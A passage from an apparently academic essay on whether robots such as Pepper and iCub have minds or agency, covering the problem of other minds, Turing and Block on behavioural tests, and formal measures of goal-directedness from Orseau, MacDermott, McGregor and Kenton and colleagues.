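The usual complaint is that Mill generalised from a single case. Philosophy Talk, a philosophy programme, compares this to noticing a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and concluding that the 200 similar cars on the freeway all have one. Nor can anyone check Mill's conclusion, because nobody can look into another mind the way a driver could look into the other cars. The philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that even telepathy would not help, because a feeling I had by telepathy would be mine and not yours.

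Alec Hyslop defends a version of the argument that starts from causes instead of behaviour. Two people might behave alike for different reasons, so inferring the same effect from the same cause is safer than inferring the same cause from the same behaviour. If a certain state of my brain makes me thirsty, a similar state of your brain should make you thirsty. One case may then be enough to generalise from, as when a chemist who has carefully melted one pure sample of a metal expects other samples to melt at the same temperature.

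Hyslop's version makes the argument stronger for people but almost useless for robots. Pepper has no brain, and nothing in its circuits closely resembles the physical states that make a person thirsty or want to say hello. So the argument gives no reason to think that Pepper has a mind. It also gives no reason to think that Pepper lacks one, since different causes can sometimes have the same effect. An investigator who relied on analogy alone could never recognise an agent whose design was very unlike a human's.

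### The best explanation of behaviour

Many philosophers now prefer a different argument, that people can believe in other minds because thoughts and feelings are the best explanation of what others do. Physicists likewise believe in electrons, which they cannot see, because electrons explain what they can see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers thinks this argument is about as good a solution as we will get.

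The argument from the best explanation works only if the rival explanations are worse. Robert Pargetter considered three rivals in 1984 and found them all implausible. The first is that God works other people like puppets, the second is that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes, and the third is that other people have mental states of an entirely different kind from mine. Andrew Melnyk objected that outward behaviour alone is not enough evidence for minds, and that people also rely on what they know from their own case. If he is right, this argument still has some of the weakness of Mill's.

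Inference to the best explanation can be applied to a robot, because it does not require the robot to resemble a person inside, but the rival explanations are much better for a robot than for a person. Researchers often control robots like puppets, as they did with iCub's greetings and the small robot that moved the cube, whereas the idea that someone controls the neighbours this way is far-fetched. When Pepper chooses a cheerful line for a sad face, a fixed script explains the choice completely. Pargetter's third rival is also harder to dismiss, since a robot's internal states, if they count as mental at all, might be very unlike a person's.

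A mechanical explanation doesn't always rule out a mental one. A neuroscientist who traced every nerve signal in a woman's arm would not have shown that she had no intention of picking up her cup, since the signals might be how her intention works. Similarly, an engineer could explain the water-carrying robot's route by its stored estimates of reward without showing that it has no goal. A mechanism counts against a goal when no part of it functions as one, as in a script that runs to the end whether or not it achieves anything.

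### Responding without inferring

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that people infer that others have minds. In *Human Beings and Automatons*, Säätelä explains Wittgenstein's contrast between an opinion and an attitude. Someone who sees a friend crying sees that the friend is sad and goes over to comfort them, without first observing facial movements, weighing the evidence and forming the opinion that the friend has a mind. Wittgenstein called this "an attitude towards a soul" and thought it came before any opinion. He also thought nobody would learn anything if someone announced that their friend was not an automaton.

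Wittgenstein suggests trying to think of the children playing in the street as mere automatons. The words soon become meaningless or produce an uncanny feeling, and the idea is impossible to keep in mind while dealing with people in ordinary life. The philosopher Stanley Cavell developed this approach by saying that we *acknowledge* other people, which is a way of behaving towards them rather than knowledge about them. He thought the sceptic mistakes a difficulty in how people respond to one another for a lack of evidence.

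This view describes everyday life better than Mill's does, but it does not easily explain how an attitude could be wrong. Wittgenstein described a tribe whose members regard their slaves as machines. When an injured slave screams, the masters are no more horrified than if the ceiling had fallen on a printing press. They are surely mistaken, but if their attitude is not an opinion about the facts, it is hard to say what the mistake is. Säätelä answers that such a tribe is so alien that we can barely make sense of the example, which avoids the difficulty more than it solves it.

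Robots raise the same difficulty in reverse, because people may respond to a mind that does not exist. Techio, in *Seeing Souls*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that we can ascribe sensations only to a living human being and to what resembles one, or behaves like one. A social robot resembles a human being only in some ways, so the remark does not settle whether we can ascribe sensations to it. People's attitudes towards robots are also much less steady than their attitudes towards one another. Nobody finds it uncanny to think of Pepper as a machine. Eriko said, almost in the same breath, that the robot was not alive and that she hoped it liked her.

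In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell imagines visiting a craftsman who shows him an automaton. It looks more human on each visit, and one day it fights off the craftsman's knife and shouts that it hurts. The craftsman boasts that he built in the struggling and the words. Cavell imagines replying that the craftsman has built in too much and given the automaton a real soul. The story does not explain how to distinguish an automaton that was built to feel pain from one that was only built to shout.

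*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) takes a similar approach to consciousness. It imagines a community that spends time with AI agents, draws on the relevant science, debates the matter at length and comes to treat them as fellow conscious beings. On the paper's view, nothing more needs to be said. Applied to agency, this approach would give the community too much authority. iCub's humanlike behaviour raised people's scores on the InStance questionnaire without giving the robot any new goals, and a whole community could be misled in the same way. Wittgenstein's view is compatible with this. Säätelä points out that people react differently to a fly and a stone, but their reaction does not make the fly alive.

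### When a sign is an imitation

Engineers give social robots smiles, greetings and a steady gaze because people respond to these cues. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that this makes the cues weaker evidence of a mind. One of their examples is the viceroy butterfly, which evolved a wing pattern similar to that of the toxic monarch. Predators learn to avoid anything with the monarch's pattern, so they avoid the viceroy too.

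In their notation, S1 is the monarch's pattern, F is the toxicity that S1 normally indicates, and S2 is the viceroy's similar pattern. The viceroy has S2 because predators treat S1 as a sign of F, and it would have S2 for that reason whether or not it was toxic itself. A predator that knew this could not infer from S2 that the viceroy is toxic.

They apply the same analysis to a toy that plays the word "hello" when a child switches it on. When a person says hello (S1), it normally indicates an intention to greet (F). The toy makes the same sound (S2), but only because its designers knew how children would react to it. The designers may have intended the toy to greet its owner, but the toy has no such intention.

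Suppose, for illustration, that people who intend to greet someone say hello 90 times in 100, and people with no such intention say it once in 100. Hearing a person say hello then multiplies the odds that they intend to greet someone by 90. The toy would play its recording every time somebody switched it on, whether or not it had any intentions, so hearing it say hello leaves the odds that it intends to greet someone unchanged.

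Schwitzgebel and Pober are mainly concerned with consciousness. They think we should assume by default that an alien is conscious if it steps out of a spaceship and greets us, but should not assume this about a social robot that greets us as it leaves the factory. Their argument also applies to agency, because the toy lacks an intention. Dretske thought that a creature's past partly determines whether it has beliefs at all. Schwitzgebel and Pober take no position on that. They claim only that knowing how a robot came to show a sign should change how much we infer from it.

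*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends the opposite view. It considers an AI system that imitates people perfectly in every kind of interaction. It argues that, since we believe in other people's minds because of their behaviour, consistency requires us to draw the same conclusion about this system on the same evidence. The paper acknowledges that nobody may ever build such a system, but uses it to test what consistency demands.

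Consistency requires treating the same evidence in the same way, but our evidence about robots and humans differs. We know that the robot behaves like a human because its makers wanted it to resemble one. An art dealer can consistently value two identical paintings differently if she knows that one came from a forger's studio. The consistency argument is stronger where the observer does not know the history of either the robot or the human, or where the imitation is so demanding that it could hardly succeed without actual agency.

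Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic may have the feature it imitates. Sometimes acquiring the feature is the easiest way to imitate it. For example, the obvious way for a mimic to behave for years as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a robot has a mind, but it shows that someone who thinks so needs a reason besides the imitated sign.

The argument also does not apply to some of a robot's behaviour. Pepper's makers gave it large eyes because people like them, but the water-carrying robot goes to the kitchen because earlier trips led to reward, not because the trip reminds anyone of a person. If the hallway is blocked and the robot finds another way round, it is not imitating anything. Such a detour may therefore be better evidence of agency than a charming greeting.

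### Goals are easier to check than feelings

The problem of other minds is hardest to answer for felt experience. According to Avramides, the seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche thought that we can guess another person's thoughts with more certainty than their sensations. Goals seem easier still to infer. Suppose a resident of the nursing home reaches towards a table that has a glass of water and a newspaper on it. A caregiver can find out which one the resident wants by moving them apart and seeing where her hand goes. No similar experiment would show the caregiver what the water tastes like to the resident.

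A goal affects what someone does when circumstances change, but it is much less clear how a feeling must affect behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober rely on the same point when they define complex goal-seeking by patterns of behaviour, without assuming that anything that shows them is conscious. Biologists do the same when they discuss the goals of bacteria.

How much of the problem remains depends on what agency requires. If a robot only has to correct its behaviour in ways that bring about some result, investigators can look for those corrections as they would for any other physical process. Butlin's account also requires a certain kind of learning, but engineers may have a record of that. The problem remains fully for someone who thinks, like Himma, that deliberation requires consciousness. It may also remain for Aronsson and Holm, whose inherent agent must relate to its past as its own.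 If that means having a sense of oneself, no amount of rerouting would show that a robot has one.

Engineers can also examine a robot in ways that they cannot examine a person. They can read Pepper's scripts, record every signal that passes between its camera and its motors, and restart it in exactly the same state with one thing changed. Ayer's point about telepathy still applies to feelings, since reading a robot's records does not make someone feel what the robot might feel. But an engineer can find out whether a failed delivery changes the robot's next route without sharing its point of view. Engineers may have access to the machinery without understanding it, especially when the machine has learned its own internal states, but that is a practical difficulty, separate from the problem of other minds.

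The problem of other minds does not rule out a test of whether a robot steers its behaviour towards a goal, although no such test could satisfy every sceptic. The problem may rule out any test for a kind of agency that includes felt experience.

### Tests by conversation

The most famous test of a machine is based on its conversation, not its internal workings. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with the question "Can machines think?" and warns against answering it by studying how people commonly use the words. He replaces the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine tries to mislead the judge, and the person tries to help. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly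 after five minutes.

Turing expected some readers to object that a machine thinks only if it feels itself thinking. He replied that, by that standard, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. Instead of arguing about this, people follow the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Turing suggested that people could treat a machine similarly if its answers were good enough. In one imagined exchange, a judge proposes changing "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet to "a winter's day", and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

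The reply works well against people who apply a stricter standard to machines for no reason. But a convention is a rule about how to treat others, and following it does not show that they think. We also have reasons to extend the convention to people that do not apply to robots, such as their having brains and upbringings similar to ours. The mimicry argument is another reason for caution, because a machine in Turing's game has to give answers that a judge will take for a person's, and Schwitzgebel and Pober tell us to discount that kind of success.

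Aronsson and Holm say that Pepper passes the Turing test for Eriko because it seems to respond meaningfully to her questions. This is a very loose use of the test, since Eriko could see that she was talking to a robot, had no human candidate to compare it with, and was chatting about her lunch rather than asking questions meant to expose a machine.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them was intelligent, so even a perfect performance would not be enough to show intelligence.

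His example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up the answers. A large team of programmers writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party responds sensibly. Each time the judge types a message, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and sends the reply that comes next. In an online comment as NedBlock (2010), he stressed that the programmers must prepare for *every* string of letters and spaces that a judge could type. If the judge describes a laser, or a similar device that would break the laws of physics, the machine already has an intelligent person's response to that description. Because the machine only looks up replies, all the intelligence seems to belong to the programmers.

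Nobody could build this machine. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴³, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needed the machine to be conceivable, so this does not refute him, but it limits what his example shows about real robots. A robot that copes sensibly with a great variety of unforeseen situations cannot be looking up each response in a complete list, because no such list would fit inside it. A modest list may be enough for a short, predictable conversation, and ten minutes about lunch and plans for the afternoon is much closer to that.

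The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends tests like Turing's but calls Block's argument the best one against them. Others think the argument fails. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, a better behavioural test might expose the machine without anyone examining how it works inside. McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, doubts that we can dismiss the machine so quickly. Its table could be an optimised version of a computer model of a mind, produced automatically by rules for transforming programs. Anyone willing to ascribe mental states to the model should also ascribe them to the table.

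McDermott's point is useful for thinking about agency because a system that uses a table may still have a goal. The water-carrying robot could store its estimates of reward in a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each action. It would choose an action by looking up the highest number in the row for its current situation. Butlin would still count it as an agent, because the numbers came from the results of its own actions. He would not count a robot whose programmers had typed in the same numbers by hand. On this view, the problem with Block's machine seems to be that nothing it did helped determine what was in its table, not that it uses one.

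### A person or a program at the button

*Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) reports a version of Turing's test without words, which gave people much less to go on than a conversation would. Pairs of participants did a button-pressing task, the joint Simon task, with an iCub robot beside them. In a Simon task, people typically respond to one feature of what they see, such as its colour, and ignore where it appears. In the joint version, two partners share the responses between them.

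Sometimes the other member of the pair controlled iCub's button presses from another room, and sometimes a computer program did. The participants had to judge which. The robot's body was the same in both conditions, so any clue had to come from how it pressed the button.

The researchers were interested in variability. People never take exactly the same time to respond, so a robot that pressed the button after precisely 400 milliseconds on every trial would soon be recognizable as a machine. To avoid this, the researchers slightly varied the average human response profile, according to the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), where they worked. The robot's reaction times fell within the human range, but their distribution had a different shape. People's reaction times usually cluster around a fairly fast value, with a long tail of slow responses, and a program can match the overall spread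 without matching that pattern.

Participants detected human control of the robot more often than chance would predict, but they could not tell when the program controlled it. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the program passed their nonverbal Turing test and that people may use the range of variability as a hint of humanness.

These two results are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose participants answered "person" on 60 of 100 trials when a person was in control, and on 50 of 100 when the program was. They would be right more often than chance in the first case and no better than chance in the second. Their answers would still contain a little information, since 60 of their 110 "person" answers, or about 55%, would be correct. If they had answered "person" 60 times in both cases, they would have shown only a preference for that answer and learned nothing from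 the robot.

The experiment is unusually useful for the question of agency because the right answer is known in advance. In one condition, an agent was behind every button press, a person who was trying to do the task. In the other, a program produced delays of a suitable length, and on most accounts of agency it was not trying to do anything. People sitting beside the robot could not reliably see this large difference. They are therefore unlikely to notice by eye whether a robot that acts alone is pursuing a goal of its own.

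This conclusion needs some care, because a button press conveys very little information. The same participants might have noticed the program quickly if they had been able to change the rules of the task or ask the robot to pass them a pen. They also had to say whether a human was in control, which is a different question from whether an agent was, since a trained monkey at the controls would have been an agent but not a person. Even in the teleoperated condition, the agent was in the other room, so participants who correctly answered "person" had learned about the source of the robot's movements, not about any agency in iCub.

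### The bear, the wolf and the person-detector

Aronsson and Holm propose that anything able to treat something else as an agent shows a sign of being an inherent agent itself, whether or not it seems human. Their example, adapted from Kohn's discussion of a scarecrow, is the robotic wolf in Takikawa. A person would be unlikely to mistake the device for a wolf, so the farmers had to imagine how a wolf looks to a bear. By expecting the bear to be fooled, they attributed agency to it. If the bear was fooled, it attributed agency to the robot, but the robot did not attribute agency to anything. On this test, the farmers and the bear have inherent agency and the robot does not, which is the answer most people would give.

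The test works less well on slightly more capable machines. Aronsson and Holm remark that Pepper can more or less reliably distinguish people from lifeless objects, and so comes close to attributing agency to others. But a simple person-detector can make the same distinction. Suppose the wolf had a sensor that set off a howl when a bear approached but not when branches moved in the wind. It would then sort agents from other things, so by the same reasoning it would come close to having inherent agency, even though it would be no more of an agent than a burglar alarm is.

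They could answer that sorting is different from attributing agency. To attribute agency to a bear, a machine would have to treat it as something that acts on goals and beliefs. Psychologists have a test for part of this ability. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff argued that chimpanzees predict what others will do by attributing mental states to them. Dennett and other commentators replied that a convincing test would have to involve a *false* belief, because someone who expects another person to act on a true belief may be thinking only about the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised such a test for children in 1983. In a typical version, a boy puts some chocolate in one cupboard, his mother moves it to another while he is out, and the child has to say where the boy will look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children aged 4 to 6 could represent the false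 belief and 3-year-olds could not, though later experiments found signs of this ability in 15-month-old infants.

Even this stricter test is a poor guide to agency, because attributing agency and having it are different abilities, and either can occur without much of the other. Three-year-olds who give the wrong answer about the chocolate can still climb on a chair to get some. A robot could pass if its programmers had it store the place where each resident last saw her glasses. If a caregiver moved a pair while their owner was asleep, the robot would update its map of the room but not the entry for that resident, and it would correctly predict that she would look in the old place. It would have represented her false belief, at least in a thin sense, but it would not follow that the robot wanted anything.

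The test is also hard to apply to the bear, because an observer would have to know what the bear took the wolf to be. Perhaps the bear took it for a dangerous animal, or perhaps it avoided a large, strange, moving object as it might avoid a falling tree. Aronsson and Holm admit that nobody can be sure what the bear truly thinks, so nobody can be sure that it passes their test. The test was supposed to help us find out about a mind we cannot observe directly, but we would already have to know what that mind was thinking to get the result. Any further sign that the bear attributes agency would raise the same question.

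They could avoid the regress by defining attribution in terms of behaviour. For example, a bear would count as attributing agency to the wolf if it kept out of the wolf's line of sight and relaxed when the wolf faced the other way. Zoologists could observe that without knowing what the bear thinks. But engineers could also build a robot that stays out of sight of anything with eyes, and it would be a more elaborate version of the person-detector. A zoologist who wanted to know whether the bear was acting towards a goal would do better to ignore how it regards the wolf, block its usual path to the village, and see whether it found another.

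## Can agency be measured from behaviour?

A bear that finds another path to a village after someone blocks its usual one probably wants something there. But a single detour could be luck, and most animals and robots also make many movements that have no clear goal. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to calculate how strongly a system's recorded behaviour suggests a goal.

### Agent or device?

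Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same system. A device description gives a rule for how the system responds to what it senses. In an agent description, the system has a goal and mostly does whatever best serves it. They test which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

Since there are many possible rules and many possible goals, the calculation averages over each family. Let M_d be the average probability of the behaviour across the device descriptions, and M_g the average across the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

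P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose its paths, so it had no goals of its own, like the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film. The results show only which description fits each path.

Treated as a device, the triangle responds to its last move and whatever is in the square ahead. These can combine in 24 ways, which allows about 280 trillion different rules for choosing among its four moves. The calculation doesn't require the rule in advance. The first time a combination occurs, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time that combination occurs, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, so a consistent device soon becomes easy to predict.

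Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. The calculation finds the best moves towards each balloon from every square. An agent is expected to make one of these moves except when it makes a mistake, and the probability of its path is averaged over every mistake rate from 0 to 100%. If there is only one best move at each step and the triangle makes it 20 times in a row, the path has a probability of 1/21 given that balloon as the goal. Moving at random would produce the same 20 moves with a probability of about one in a trillion.

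The results are negative log likelihoods (−ln of each probability), so a lower number means a better description. Each decrease of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
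| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 if agents can switch goals, 92.14 if they cannot |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Circling is easier to describe as a device's behaviour, by odds of more than 200 million to 1. When the triangle heads straight for a balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have done, but the odds still favoured an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach.

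The interpretation of the path that changes direction depends heavily on the observer's idea of an agent. The triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then went to the green one. If agents never change their goals, this looks like very poor pursuit of any one balloon, and the odds favour the device description by about a trillion to 1. If agents occasionally change their minds, the odds for the same path favour the agent description by an even larger margin. The choice between these assumptions isn't arbitrary, because people and animals do change their minds, and an observer who knows this has a better theory of agents.

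For the wall-following triangle, the calculation never compared the goal of avoiding walls with the rule "turn when there is a wall ahead", because the list of possible goals contained only the four balloons. For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability of a device, but it divides all the probability between agent and device even when neither explains the movement. An observer who gave each direction an equal chance at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description.

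For Orseau and colleagues, Dennett's example of a thermostat is a borderline case because describing its mechanism ("start heating if it is too cold") takes about as many words as describing its goal ("keep the room close to the right temperature"). The same is true of a Pepper robot that turns its head towards whoever is speaking. But the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead is much easier to describe by its goal, because a full description of its mechanism would be a long list of numbers. Unlike Butlin's account, this test does not depend on how the program got those numbers.

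A fair comparison is harder when it covers every device that a computer could simulate, because these include programs that work out the best way to reach a goal and then carry it out. Any agent description can therefore be rewritten as a device description that includes the planning program. The penalty for including it is fixed, which limits how far the evidence can ever favour an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But agents' planning would not be penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose penalising goals more heavily to compensate. They accept that the final probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

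### How much does a goal help with prediction?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on one side of it and nothing on the other. The mouse can smell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Its supposed goal is represented by a utility function, U, which is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Since a mouse could want cheese and still make mistakes, the observer considers a whole range of imaginary mice. Each chooses an action a with probability

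p(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

where the sum covers every available action b. The number β represents how reliably the mouse's choices follow the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more often it goes to the cheese. These models have maximum entropy, which means that they are as random as possible for a given rate of success and assume nothing else about the mouse.

For a single choice among n actions, the score is

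MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over what the real mouse does. For a series of choices, the observer adds up the terms.

If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best-fitting imaginary mouse has β = ln 2, because exp(β) is then 2, exp(−β) is 1/2, and 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average of ln p(a) is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing it is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

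A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. This makes sense if the score measures whether the cheese matters to what the mouse does, since a mouse that avoids cheese every time is unlikely to be doing so by accident. It is odd if the score is supposed to measure pursuit of cheese, and MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such a mouse's score negative.

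The score measures the amount of evidence for a goal, so it grows with the number of choices. Over eleven choices like this one, a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time would score about 2.12 nats, slightly more than a perfect mouse would score over three choices. The higher score would not show that the less reliable mouse is more of an agent. The same problem would arise in comparing a robot that can only nod with one that can walk around a building.

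In a small simulation, MacDermott and colleagues measured how goal-directed programs were as they crossed a grid beside a cliff, while a wind sometimes blew them towards the edge. The score fell almost to zero as the programs made more of their moves at random. The researchers then enlarged the target for programs that behaved perfectly. The score for reaching it fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy target is generally weaker evidence of a goal.

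However, when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The programs always headed for the nearest target squares, so they seemed to be aiming only for those. An observer who didn't know what the designers had rewarded would have attributed to the programs a narrower goal than the one they were built to achieve.

The result also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of giving exactly those responses. A Pepper robot with fixed scripts would score as perfectly goal-directed towards reciting them. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. The observer still has to choose which goals to measure, and a low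 score may only mean that the system has a goal the observer didn't measure.

### A goal for every behaviour

If the observer may choose any goal and any beliefs, some combination will always fit the robot's behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else designed. The theorist knows how the robot would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than anyone could learn by watching it. The theorist then looks for an imaginary world, and a definition of success in that world, for which the robot's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The imaginary world represents the robot's beliefs, so it need not resemble the real one.

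Every system has at least one description of this kind. For example, we can describe any robot as acting in a world where success is certain whatever it does, so that its actual behaviour is as good as any other. This description is trivial because it doesn't help us predict what the robot will do.

The theorist could therefore insist on goals and beliefs for which no other behaviour would do as well as the robot's. McGregor and his co-authors prove in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, that the systems with such a description are exactly the deterministic ones, meaning those whose behaviour involves no chance. A Pepper with fixed scripts would qualify, because it behaves just as a rational agent would if it believed that the slightest departure from the scripts would make success impossible for ever.

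A robot that chooses between two courses of action by tossing a coin does not qualify. Its chance of success is the average of the chances it would have by always taking one course or always taking the other. The average cannot be higher than both, so tossing the coin is never the only best choice.

It doesn't help to require the robot's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new information. McGregor and colleagues show that if a description fits the robot now, an updated version will fit it later. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that the robot has not yet succeeded. For example, a robot that wants to deliver one glass of water and can't tell whether it has done so should act as if it hasn't, because if it has, nothing it does now matters.

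Interpreting a machine's internal states has a similar problem. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, find that even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences a world outside it, though its "actions" exist only in that interpretation.

These results rule out defining an agent as anything that behaves rationally given some goal and some beliefs, because that definition makes everything an agent, including a stone. They also raise a difficulty for Orseau and colleagues, since a test for agency needs something that only agents do. But the results do not prove that every system is an agent in any interesting sense, or that every description is equally good. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot rank descriptions, and they doubt that anyone would find it useful to credit a real agent with a belief like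 Pepper's about the one wrong word.

A preference for short descriptions gives a fairly good reason to reject that belief. A full statement of it would have to list everything in Pepper's scripts, so it would be at least as long as the device description and would predict nothing more. The triangle's goals were also limited to four balloons, and the calculation assumed it had a correct map of the grid. A behavioural test is uninformative without limits like these, and an investigator has to justify them with something besides the behaviour, such as knowledge of what the robot can sense.

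McGregor and colleagues suspect that the limits of an agent's abilities will help to separate good descriptions from bad ones. They discuss a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple version, she has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but the junctions look the same and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She fails if she always turns or always goes straight on, so the best she can do is toss a coin at each junction, which works a quarter of the time. Her random behaviour looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know about her memory.

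### The maze with no cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses stories about a mouse in a maze to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one, the mouse may be looking for cheese, but the maze has none. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as doing everything possible to get cheese. In another, a stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so staying still is the best it could do. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will end up in it whichever way it goes.

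MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 on the measure for a goal it cannot affect. If every action gives a mouse the same utility, the only model of it as wanting cheese is one that moves at random, which predicts its behaviour no better than guessing. The black hole also scores 0 for this reason. Rajcic and Søgaard think such cases make the behavioural definition too permissive, because a system would count as pursuing anything outside its influence, but the measure gives the opposite result.

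Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards cheese. That is true, but only because all of it provides equally little evidence. The measure's real weakness is that it can miss a goal. A starving mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze would score 0 for getting cheese, the same as the stone. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness. Putting cheese in the maze would solve this by distinguishing the mouse from the stone.

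A related worry is that a system may want something it can't get. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Tom Everitt and others that estimates what a system can do and then checks how fully it uses those abilities on a task. They grant that this could, in theory, handle the case of the stone.

They have a stronger objection about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. For any description of the goal, someone can add another condition that the mouse's behaviour so far also satisfies. The simulation with the cliff had this problem, since the programs' behaviour fitted a target of one or two squares as well as it fitted the larger target.

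MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices are connected to a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high on the measure for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if the water-carrying robot can affect a resident's thirst only by getting a glass into her hand, the robot can never score higher for wanting to relieve her thirst than for wanting the glass in her hand.

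An investigator can still rule out particular descriptions of a goal. If the mouse ignores bread and runs to a different piece of cheese, it doesn't just want food, and it doesn't want only the original piece. No series of experiments would exclude every refinement, but this is also true of people. Eriko may have wanted to talk to Pepper, to any robot or to anyone who would listen, and she might not have been able to say which. That wouldn't mean she wanted nothing. The objection shows that the exact content of a goal may be uncertain or even indefinite, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether a system has goals.

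The last story is the most relevant to social robots. Two mice, each able to smell the cheese, decide where to go at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the first will do. Even if they take turns, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

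A social robot is nearly always in this position, because people respond to it while it responds to them. But the difficulty is mostly practical. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. An experimenter can also simplify the problem by replacing the second mouse with one that follows a fixed plan of movement.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Abel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about frames, and the same reply applies, since that fit depends on the system as well as the model. Rajcic and Søgaard do not want researchers to abandon these measures, but recommend also watching systems in realistic simulations, where one could look for traits such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. But it is hard to recognise persistence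 without some idea of what the system is persisting in. A robot that keeps driving into a wall might be trying to get through it or might have a broken sensor.

### What if its actions had different effects?

Most of these difficulties come from observing a system in only one set of circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the circumstances. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

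Their own mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

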